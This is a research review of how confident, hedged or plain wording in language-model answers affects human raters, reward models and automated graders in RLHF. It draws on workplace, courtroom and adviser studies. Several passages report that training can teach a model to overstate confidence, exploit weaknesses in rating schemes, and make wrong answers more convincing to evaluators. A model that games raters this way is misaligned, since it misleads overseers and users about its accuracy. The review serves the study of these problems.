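The researchers measured calibration by expected calibration error, where lower values are better. They sorted the estimates into bands, found the gap in each band between the average estimate and the share of answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, weighting each gap by the band's share of the estimates. Suppose people give half the answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% of those are right, and they give the other half a 60% chance and 50% of those are right. The expected calibration error is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

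A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
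| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people reading matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities carried much more information about which were right. On the multiple-choice questions, people's miscalibration came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at spotting the wrong answers.

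In the second experiment, 179 of the participants read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Each step up in expressed confidence raised people's estimates. For every step and all three models, the data were more than 100 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

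In the shortest version, the explanation was a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", so only the expressed confidence varied. In the longer versions the reasoning varied too, because the researchers asked the model to explain why it was or wasn't sure. One short explanation, for a physics question whose correct answer was A, started with doubts about A and ended with D as the answer. The reported tests of expressed confidence don't include a separate result for the one-sentence version, so we can't tell from them how much of the effect came from wording alone.

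The matched-wording rows in the table show results when expressed confidence follows the model's internal confidence. To simulate this, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. They chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data, which inflates those results. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people still reached an AUC of 0.649 and a calibration error of 0.203, both better than with ordinary explanations.

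Deleting all the confidence language would remove this benefit. Matched wording did not, however, help participants choose more correct answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They had learned which answers to doubt but often did not know the correct ones, which may not matter for a rater who only has to score an answer.

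These models are old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so a rater is most likely to see unjustified confidence on the questions that are hardest to check.

### Changing only the opening phrase

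Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, came closer to isolating the effect of wording. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional search engine. One group saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" instead of "Yes" or "No". The third saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

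Half the search engine's answers were wrong, and the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so participants could not tell from a hedge whether an answer was right.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
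| Intention to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less and get more answers right, but lowered their intention to use it. Intention to use the system was the closest outcome to a quality rating that Kim and colleagues measured. If users' thumbs-up clicks followed the same pattern, training on them would discourage wording that had helped those users. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects on agreement, confidence and accuracy, none statistically significant, and didn't reduce the intention to use the system.

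An exploratory analysis covered the system's wrong answers separately. Participants who saw no hedges answered only 33.0% of these questions correctly, so they accepted about two in three of the system's errors. Those in the group with first-person hedges answered 43.6% correctly when the system's answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it had one. When the answer was hedged, 34.1% of them reported basing their final answer partly on their own web search, compared with 23.0% when it was not. These results support the worked model's assumption that hedging prompts people to look for errors.

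In this group, hedges raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers but lowered it by 3.0 points on right ones, from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects held for other systems, adding hedges at random would help people only when the system was wrong more than about 26% of the time. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 11.7 on right ones, so the system would have to be wrong more than about 43% of the time for random hedging to help. For a model that is usually right, hedges help only if they appear mainly on the answers most likely to be wrong.

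### How people treat a plain answer

Stripping the confidence language from an answer leaves a plain answer, so the effect depends on how people treat plain answers. The worked model assumed that they would fall midway between hedged and assertive ones, with raters finding half the errors. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on ones with expressions of certainty. The results from Hosking and colleagues also suggest that raters treat plain answers much more like assertive ones than cautious ones. Dividing the error rate the crowdworkers reported by the rate the authors reported gives 21% for baseline answers, 9% for assertive answers and 57% for cautious ones.

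Suppose raters treat plain answers like assertive ones and find 40% of the errors in each. Stripping would still remove the incentive to overstate, but it would no longer help raters find errors. In the earlier example of an overconfident model, four in five wrong answers were assertive, and raters found 44% of the errors without stripping. With stripping, they would find 40%, because they would lose the few hedges the model had written.

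Deleting only boosters, such as "definitely", and leaving hedges, such as "probably", would have a different weakness. Raters would still see the model's warnings, but they would score a hedged answer lower than a plain one. Training on those scores would reward the model for dropping hedges, though not for adding boosters.

Rathi and colleagues measured reliance by showing bilingual participants a hard trivia question and only the start of a model's response, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. This isolates the effect of the wording, because participants have no answer to judge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found reliance rates for English phrases ranging from 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" to 96% for "I am certain it's". The wording probably has less effect on a rater who can read and judge the whole answer.

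The same phrase can also affect readers differently in another language. Participants were significantly more likely to rely on a hedged response in Japanese than on its English equivalent. Japanese readers' tendency to discount hedges cancels out any protection they might get from models hedging more in Japanese. A developer who used English ratings to decide which phrases to delete, or how much to deduct for them, could therefore get the wrong result in Japanese.

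To test whether expressions of confidence were informative, Rathi and colleagues had three models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, using examples in the prompt to make them include such expressions. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of the answers that expressed strong certainty, and two Llama 3.1 models were wrong in 39% and 49%. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it expressed strong certainty than when it didn't. The Llama models showed no significant difference, so a rater would have lost no useful information if those expressions of certainty had been deleted. Models may express confidence more selectively when the prompt doesn't make them do it.

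### Which outcomes follow from wording alone

The four sets of experiments differ in what they changed and what they measured:

| Study | Did only the wording change? | Quality rating | Trust | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Only in the one-sentence version | No | Yes | Indirectly |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
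| Rathi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of these experiments asked people to rate the quality of answers that differed only in wording, which is the test that matters most for RLHF. Hosking and colleagues collected ratings, but the answers also differed in content. Kim and colleagues held the content fixed, but asked people to answer questions and say whether they trusted the system, not to score its answers.

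A more trusted answer will probably get a higher rating when the rater cares mostly about correctness. But a rater might also value candour and reward an honest hedge, or prefer a friendly answer that they only half believe. Measuring how much confident wording raises ratings therefore requires people to choose between answers with the same content, or records of such choices. Later sections cover both editing studies and stored preference data.

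Adding doubt to an answer is also different from adding certainty. Kim and colleagues compared hedged answers with plain ones, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of "definitely". None of the four experiments tested verification claims such as "I ran the tests" or self-certification such as "This answer is complete". Raters might discount these as boasting or accept them as evidence of work done, and we can't tell which from the results for hedges.

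### Errors that people miss after longer checks

Confident wording is only one reason people accept wrong answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave participants much more time than a typical crowdworker has. Each of the 106 freelancers, all in the United Kingdom, worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was, read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was right most of the time, and it was right 75% of the time.

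Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They moved further towards right answers than wrong ones, so the research had some value. But many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that no information had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Half the participants also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their results. Participants chose the right answer 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, and they would have scored 75% by accepting all of the model's answers. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

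Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a model did better than either people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, participants were more accurate when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and most accurate with none. They may often have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy can raise a team's score without anyone detecting an error in the model's reasoning.

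These experiments did not vary tone, so they can't show whether plainer answers would have led people to find more errors. They show that people can miss errors for reasons unrelated to boosters. Some participants deferred to the model simply because it had a reputation for being right most of the time, and stripping would not change that reputation. When human verdicts decide the reward for stated confidence, missed errors distort that reward, and longer checks may not be enough to correct the distortion either.

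Wen and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators working under a time limit. Confident wording is not necessarily the cause, because RLHF can change an answer's arguments and evidence as well as its tone. If a model has learned to argue better for a false conclusion, deleting words like "definitely" will leave most of the argument in place.

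## Evidence from people judged by people: workplaces, courts and laboratories

In 2016, managers at a multinational financial services company rated their staff without first seeing the staff's self-evaluations, which they read before deciding in other years. The change was unplanned. The firm blamed a shortage of time, while Harvard Kennedy School, in a summary of the research, describes a software glitch. Employees filled in their self-evaluations as usual, unaware that managers would not see them. This accident is the closest field test of stripping, because employees made their claims but managers rated them without seeing those claims.

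### A year without self-evaluations

Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, compared the 2016 ratings with those from 2015, 2017 and 2018. The firm had offices in more than 20 countries, and both employees and managers used a scale from 1 to 5. In a late draft of the paper, Bohnet and colleagues give these figures:

| | Normal years | 2016 |
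|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 38,022 | 11,664 |
| Average self-rating | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| Average manager rating | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Correlation of manager rating with self-rating | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Correlation of manager rating with the previous year's | 0.38 | 0.43 |

The average manager rating fell by 0.03 points. The fall is statistically significant in the simpler comparisons, but one regression that adjusts for each employee's rating from the year before shows a rise of 0.024 points. The firm also gave managers targets for how many people should get each score. Those targets imply an average of 3.05, so they may have kept the actual average from moving much.

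The weaker correlation is more relevant to RLHF because it suggests that self-ratings had affected which employees got higher ratings. The reward model learns from differences between answers, so a uniform fall in ratings would not matter. In normal years, among employees at the same job level under the same manager, those who rated themselves a point higher got about 0.47 points more from their manager. In 2016, when self-ratings were hidden, they got about 0.44 points more. Hiding the self-ratings therefore removed about 6% of the association, or 14% after adjusting for the previous year's rating.

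Much of what remained may not be influence, because a manager and an employee who both know that the employee had a good year will tend to agree without reading each other's scores. But employees can influence managers in other ways. In the Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance*, Bohnet describes employees who knock on the manager's door the week before reviews to talk about the wonderful things they have done.

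Only one year was unusual, so something else about 2016 could have weakened the correlation. The influence of self-ratings is more credible because of two laboratory experiments that Bohnet and colleagues cite, Klimoski and Inks (1990) and Shore, Adams and Tashchian (1998). Participants who saw a high self-rating rated the other person's work higher than participants who saw none, and those who saw a low self-rating rated it lower. A high self-rating is a form of self-certification, and none of the experiments on model answers tested self-certification.

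### What managers relied on instead

In 2016, managers' ratings followed their own ratings from the previous year more closely than usual. Bohnet and colleagues interpret this as managers anchoring on those older ratings, which earlier self-evaluations may already have influenced. But they have no record of who looked up old ratings, and managers who relied more on their settled opinions of employees would produce the same pattern.

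The published paper attributes the unchanged overall gender and race gaps to this reliance on the past. Based on the draft's figures, they may also have another cause. In normal years, men rated themselves 0.14 points higher than women did, but the gap in managers' ratings was only 0.04, so hiding the self-ratings could correct little. Managers also rated employees of colour lower than white employees who had given themselves the same score, and hiding self-ratings can't remove a bias that comes from the evaluators.

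In the paper's earliest draft, *Supply- and Demand-Side Effects in Performance Appraisals* (2020), Bohnet and colleagues attributed the unchanged gaps mostly to managers' own judgements. In a later draft, subtitled *The Case of Anchoring*, they gave equal prominence to managers' access to old ratings, and in the published abstract they mention only this second explanation.

In a working-paper abstract, Bohnet and colleagues wrote that hiding self-evaluations closed the gap for women of colour in their first year as employees. In the published abstract, they more cautiously called the evidence for a benefit "suggestive". That description is better, because the p-value for the key comparison in the late draft is 0.14, too high to rule out chance.

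New employees are still the best analogy for model answers, because their managers have no earlier rating to consult. In the draft's tables, newcomers' average ratings fell in 2016 by 0.12 points for men and 0.05 for women, compared with 0.03 for the whole workforce. The 2016 newcomers may have differed from those in other years. But if the larger fall is real, self-evaluations influence ratings more when the evaluator knows little else, and someone comparing two unsigned chatbot answers knows less than almost any manager.

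The company has since decided to stop sharing self-evaluations with managers, although Bohnet acknowledges that the evidence was less powerful than the researchers would have liked. She suggests that firms could still collect self-evaluations and discuss them after managers have made up their minds. People who rate model answers could likewise score the stripped answer first and then read the full one. A second score would show how much the wording changed each rater's judgment. But the developer would have to train on the first score, because training on the second would restore the reward for assertive wording.

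### When confidence backfires

The company had no objective measure of performance, so nobody could tell which self-ratings were too high. Laboratory experiments can hold accuracy constant and vary only how confident each person sounds. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. The advisers estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both got the same number right, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

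A proper scoring rule would normally have favoured the more cautious adviser. In an invented example, both advisers are right about 18 of the 24 stocks, but one always states 75% confidence and the other 95%. The first adviser's average Brier penalty is 0.1875 and the second's is 0.2275. In Price and Stone's third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct predictions the students thought an adviser had made. A cautious adviser with a good record may therefore still be underrated unless someone counts the correct predictions.

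Advisers who want to be chosen have a reason to exploit people's preference for confident advice. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* describes an experiment in which 120 participants advised a client on which of two urns held a coin. A grid of black and white squares showed them the probability. On average they claimed more confidence than the grid justified, and they overstated it more when the client was ignoring them than when the client had chosen them. Pairwise ratings make answers compete in a similar way, and training favours the winning answer whether or not the model wants to be chosen.

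Confidence can also count against a person once an error comes to light. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, ran two experiments on how people judge witnesses. In one, as described in The Psychologist, two witnesses gave evidence about a car accident, and participants initially found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. Since the error wasn't about the accident itself, participants were using it to judge how reliable each witness's confidence was.

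A witness can therefore make a mistake and remain believable if they had expressed doubt about that point. In a follow-up with two opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, in *The benefits of knowing what you know* (2008), found that whom participants believed depended on how well each witness's confidence had matched their accuracy, and not on confidence or accuracy alone. They argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match.

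People often don't have evidence of an adviser's accuracy. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found in its first study that confidence helped accurate advisers, but confident advisers who turned out to be inaccurate had low credibility. When feedback on accuracy was unavailable or costly to get, people went back to relying on confidence. So overconfidence generally goes unpunished unless evaluators can easily find out the truth and do so.

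Most raters of model answers are closer to the condition without feedback. Even raters told to look facts up, like the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, may have little time to do it. If raters don't know which model wrote an answer, they also can't mark that model down for its past errors. A chatbot user may discover a mistake a week after clicking thumbs-up, when the rating is already in the data.

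There is less reason to remove confidence language if the developer can tell raters which answers are wrong before they score them. Raters would probably reward a confident right answer and punish a confident wrong one more than a hedged wrong one, which matches the ranking in OpenAI's *Model Spec*. Removing the confidence language would hide the difference between the two wrong answers. The experiments on witnesses and advisers don't show whether raters would penalize confident errors enough to make hedging the best choice for an unsure model.

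Some people distrust high confidence even without feedback. Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to question an appealing first answer, in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify certainty. Forecasters also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence was lower.

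Developers could therefore select more reflective raters instead of removing claims of confidence and correctness. But these raters may penalise justified confidence, and a model that varies its confidence isn't necessarily calibrated. It could learn to hedge every third sentence, whether or not it was less sure of that sentence.

People who adjust for an adviser's overconfidence may not adjust enough. Participants in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* made roughly two fifths of the ideal correction for advisers' general level of confidence. They relied too much on overconfident advisers and gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one trial to the next, even though those changes were highly predictive. A rater with the same tendencies would reward a model for generally sounding confident and give too little weight to its occasional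 expressions of doubt.

The influence of confidence probably also depends on the kind of question. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, argue that confidence should have the most influence where people find it hard to put their reasons into words. Where a question has a demonstrably correct answer, a good argument can persuade people without a confident tone. If that applies to model answers, removing claims of confidence and correctness should change ratings of open-ended advice more than ratings of a short proof that the rater can follow.

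### Limits on what experts may claim

The US Department of Justice has tried something close to deleting boosters from expert testimony. Expert witnesses in the United States often said they held an opinion to a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty". In 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the department, concluded that the phrase had no scientific meaning and could mislead judges and jurors. Later that year, on the commission's recommendation, the attorney general told the department's forensic examiners and prosecutors not to use the phrase unless a judge required it.

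The phrase carried little information, partly because lawyers and some courts expected experts to use it. An expert might have used it out of confidence or only because it was expected, much as Silva's workers all say they did a good job. Jurors lose almost no information when the phrase is deleted, though the deletion may still change their decisions.

In two experiments reported in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (2013), Garrett and Mitchell had members of the public read about an examiner who had matched a suspect's fingerprints to prints from a crime scene. Some versions described the match in simple terms, while others claimed near certainty. The wording had little effect on how likely participants thought the suspect was to be guilty. They gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted that an error was possible, and it made no difference whether the admission came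 in the examiner's own account or under cross-examination.

These results match the experiments on model answers, where people treated plain answers much more like assertive ones than hedged ones. Most people already think fingerprints are reliable, so they may find a reported match about as convincing without the phrase "near certainty" as with it. Similarly, if a chatbot has a reputation for accuracy, deleting its boosters could change ratings less than deleting its hedges.

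In *The Testimony of Forensic Identification Science* (2009), McQuiston-Surrett and Saks found a larger effect from a different change. They varied how an expert reported a comparison of hairs, and verbal descriptions such as "match" hurt the defendant's case more than numerical ones. Jurors can learn from the number how common such a match might be, so the result is not simply about tone. It suggests that replacing a vague claim with a specific one can have a larger effect than choosing a milder adjective.

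The two mock-jury experiments give little reason to expect that banning a phrase like "reasonable scientific certainty" would change many verdicts. But mock jurors don't deliberate for days or send anyone to prison, and neither experiment compared real trials before and after the commission's advice.

An eyewitness's confidence can be informative. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that when police run identification procedures properly, witnesses who are highly confident in their first identification are surprisingly accurate, while those with low confidence are prone to error. If a court removed these statements of confidence, it would be harder both to convict the guilty and to protect the innocent. However, witnesses state their confidence in a first identification before police or lawyers have had much chance to reinforce it, whereas ratings have already shaped the wording of a model trained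 with RLHF.

A developer deciding what to strip could therefore start by checking how often a model's claims of confidence appear in right and wrong answers. If the model writes "I am certain" equally often in both, the phrase resembles the expert's stock formula, and raters can do without it. If the phrase appears mostly in right answers, it is more like an eyewitness's first statement and can help raters judge accuracy. The developer would need to repeat the check during training, because rewarding the phrase can teach the model to use it in wrong answers too.

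### Employees, witnesses and models in training

The accident at the financial company showed how evaluators respond when they can't see a claim, but not how the people making the claims respond. Employees didn't know that managers couldn't see their self-ratings, so they had no reason to try another approach. The firm later decided to stop sharing self-evaluations, which could have provided a better test, but the data that Bohnet and colleagues analysed end in 2018.

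A model in training would adapt to the stripping without knowing about it, because each update favours wording that still earns a high score. If stripping removes "I checked this against official records" but leaves in a long description of the checking, training can shift the model towards such descriptions. An employee might make the same shift after a few annual reviews, but a model can go through thousands of updates against the same reward model, and training can exploit any weakness in the stripping throughout.

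Training can also amplify a slight preference among raters, as in the earlier example of "definitely". A trained model could therefore change a lot even if ratings change only modestly, as they did at the company.

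## Measurements of preference data, reward models and automated graders

Some of the choices raters have made between model answers are public. In the largest count covered here, the chosen answers contain slightly fewer boosters than the rejected ones. If raters simply favoured assertive wording, the chosen answers should contain more.

### What raters chose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for boosters and hedges. Two came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The fourth was labelled synthetic, so people may not have made all of its choices. Boosters appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, and hedges in 4.47% and 5.02%. In head-to-head comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with boosters. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with boosters.

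Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. The counts support the claim that raters don't favour certainty better than the claim that they are biased against uncertainty. The texts in a pair differ in more than their wording, and hedged answers may lose because they are worse. When the same researchers asked nine models 284 exam questions, answers with hedges were right 32% of the time and answers with boosters 53%. If hedged answers in the preference datasets are also less likely to be right, a rater who cared only about correctness would also reject them more often.

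Either way, training on these choices rewards a model for dropping "probably" but gives little reward for adding "definitely". Deleting only boosters such as "definitely" before rating would therefore remove wording that these raters already mildly disliked.

### What a reward model learned from those choices

OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had trained a public reward model on the four datasets, so Zhou and colleagues could test what it had learned from them. They had the model score only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings with boosters 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86.

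The order of the scores matches the raters' choices, but the gaps are far larger. If the scores follow the usual logistic formula, a plain opening would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. The test may exaggerate the gap because a reply that stops before giving the answer is unlike the complete texts in the training data. The test is better evidence of which wording the reward model prefers than of how much a hedge would lower a full answer's score.

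The researchers also compared models from before and after RLHF, using OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's Llama 2. The models produced more hedges than boosters before RLHF and more boosters than hedges after it. This is surprising if neither the raters nor the reward model favored boosters. A likely explanation is that 40 of the 49 prompts asked the models to express their certainty, which discouraged plain answers, so a model that had learned to avoid hedges would use boosters instead. The evidence is indirect, though, because these models were not necessarily trained on the same datasets as OpenAssistant's reward model.

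### What readers lose when hedges disappear

Training that discourages hedges produces plain answers, which people tend to trust. Zhou and colleagues measured this trust with an opening-words test like the one Rathi and colleagues used. Zhou's team showed 25 people 106 questions each about obscure capital cities. Participants relied on the chatbot nearly 90% of the time after either a booster or a plain opening. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

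Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. Half the answers were wrong, so always relying on the chatbot would also have scored zero.

In one group, right answers always came with boosters and wrong ones with hedges. These participants made the right decision 97% of the time, and after 20 rounds they relied on almost every answer with a booster and almost none with a hedge. The questions were too hard for them to do this from their own knowledge. Accurate confidence language can therefore be very useful to people who get feedback on it.

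In the other two groups, five of the first 20 answers were misleading. For the overconfident group, these were wrong answers that the chatbot gave with words expressing certainty, and participants relied on them 73% of the time. For the underconfident group, they were correct answers that the chatbot hedged.

| Chatbot's early errors | Right decisions during the misleading rounds | Right decisions afterwards |
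|---|---|---|
| Boosters on wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on right answers | 66% | 98% |

Underconfidence hurt participants' performance more than overconfidence did at first, but they recovered from it fully. Those who had used the overconfident chatbot still did worse later, even after its wording became accurate. They also started relying on some hedged answers, although every hedged answer in their game was wrong. The researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth of participants, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than these results suggest.

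### Two copies of the same answer

The preference data can't separate the effect of an answer's wording from the effect of its quality. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to doing this by adding confidence scores to existing answers. They used RewardBench, a public test set that pairs a better ("chosen") answer to each prompt with a worse ("rejected") one. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to these answers, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction before each question asked for a confidence score, so that the added line would make sense.

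The main test covered the reward model ArmoRM and the language model Tulu 2 DPO, which was trained by direct preference optimisation and whose probabilities imply a reward for each answer.

| Condition | Answers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Chosen against rejected, no scores | Both models mostly preferred the chosen answer |
| Scores reversed | Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | Rejected answers won much more often |
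| Same chosen answer | High confidence against low | Both models favoured high confidence |
| Same rejected answer | High confidence against low | Both models favoured high confidence |

The second condition shows that the number can outweigh quality, but it mixes the two. Suppose the reward is the sum of a part for the answer, q, and a bonus, b, for a high score instead of a low one. A rejected answer then wins if

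b > q(chosen) − q(rejected).

The number of reversals therefore depends on both the size of the bonus and how close the answers were. When both copies contain the same answer, q cancels and the rewards differ only by b.

The pairs of rejected answers matter most. A good reward model should prefer high confidence on a good answer, but preferring it on a bad answer suggests that the reward model is responding to the stated number regardless of whether it is deserved. However, "rejected" only means worse than the alternative. One rejected answer that Leng and colleagues reproduce gives sensible-looking advice on how to detail a car, and a model that stated high confidence in it would not obviously be overconfident.

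The test also doesn't show whether a reward model rewards high confidence scores or penalises low ones, because it compares the two directly. A model that only penalised low confidence would give the same result, and that explanation would fit the scores from OpenAssistant's model. Testing responses with no confidence line, or with the confidence score set at 5, would help to separate the two explanations.

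When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction asking for confidence, a wider set of reward models still favoured high confidence scores, but less strongly, so the instruction contributes to the effect. Ordinary chatbot answers rarely end with such a score, and the researchers note that the usual reward-model datasets generally lack them. The reward models probably learned this preference from other wording and extended it to scores. The preference might be weaker or stronger for phrases like "I'm sure".

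Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. Before training, the scores were spread across the scale, but afterward most were high. They suggest that biased reward models could have caused this change, although the comparison doesn't rule out other effects of training. They then trained models with corrected rewards, which a later section covers.

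### Automated graders with the right answer in front of them

A language model that grades answers may be swayed by hedges even when it has an answer key. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test for this. In its question-answering part, the grader sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common boosters or hedges to existing answers, and people checked that the results sounded natural. These edits didn't change the facts in the answers, so a reliable grader should give the same verdict with or without them.

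The results for answers originally written by GPT-4 show how much two Llama 3 graders differed. These are the shares of answers that each grader marked correct:

| Answer and wording | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Right, with booster | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Right, with hedge | 47.8% | 91.8% |
| Wrong, plain | 53.2% | 32.1% |
| Wrong, with booster | 38.4% | 26.3% |
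| Wrong, with hedge | 12.8% | 23.8% |

The smaller grader failed more than half of the right answers when they contained a hedge. It also passed more than half of the wrong answers when they were plain. Boosters lowered its pass rate too, which again suggests that it favors plain text over confident text.

In training, these differences would reward a model for answering plainly instead of hedging. If the model had a 70% chance of being right, hedging would lower its chance of passing by about 45 percentage points with the 8B grader and 5 with the 70B grader. The 5-point figure is close to the 6-point advantage of assertion in the worked rating model. It is also less certain, because the sample included only 156 wrong answers, and hedging changed the 70B grader's verdict on a net 13 of them.

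The 8B grader's penalty for hedging was nearly flat, at 47 points for right answers and 40 for wrong ones. In the worked model, a developer could cancel a flat bias with a fixed adjustment. But the size of this penalty depended on which model had written the answer. For answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it was 26 points for right answers and 19 for wrong ones, so a fixed adjustment set on GPT-4's answers would have been far too large for Bing's.

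Some of the hedges may have sounded like refusals. One example begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then names an actor. A strict grader could reasonably decide that this isn't an answer, but that grading would still teach a model to avoid expressing uncertainty.

In a second part of EMBER, graders had to choose the correct answer from a pair in which either answer, both or neither contained a booster or hedge. The researchers ran each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Across both parts they tested five graders, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and most did best with plain text and worst with hedges. In another test, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers shifted over 30% of graders' preferences to a weaker model.

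People who judged EMBER's answers went by correctness and ignored the hedges, unlike many of the raters and users in earlier experiments. This may be because EMBER asks people to decide whether an answer is right and, in its question-answering part, gives them a reference answer. If so, giving raters an answer key could remove much of the human bias without editing the answers, though it would not be enough for a small automated grader.

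EMBER's graders date from 2023 and 2024, so its figures don't describe the best current models. The effect shrank as models became more capable, which suggests that a stronger grader should be less affected. But training runs need very many grades, and developers still choose small graders to save money. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) uses one with 4 billion parameters, half the size of the smaller Llama grader. This grader has a newer base model and was trained specifically for grading, so its size alone doesn't show that it penalises hedges. Its size is still a reason to run EMBER's test on whichever grader sets the reward.

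### Instructions that disagree about doubt

Developers can also tell a grader how to treat confidence. Liu and Wang instruct their grader not to reward length, headings, polish or "confident wording" by themselves. An answer whose central claim is wrong should normally score below 40 out of 100, however confident it sounds, and the grader must not assume that a plausible claim is true. These rules seem intended to keep the grader from rewarding presentation in place of accuracy. Liu and Wang's sample criteria also give credit for claims that are "appropriately qualified when uncertain".

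By contrast, the instructions in *Rubricon*, also from October 2026, flag criteria that reward "epistemic hedging", such as saying that data is unavailable, over reasonable assumptions and usable analysis. The stated concern is that a weak, evasive answer could pass such a criterion while a strong one fails. The same check flags criteria that reward an answer for declaring a method instead of carrying it out correctly, so it would also deny credit for some verification claims.

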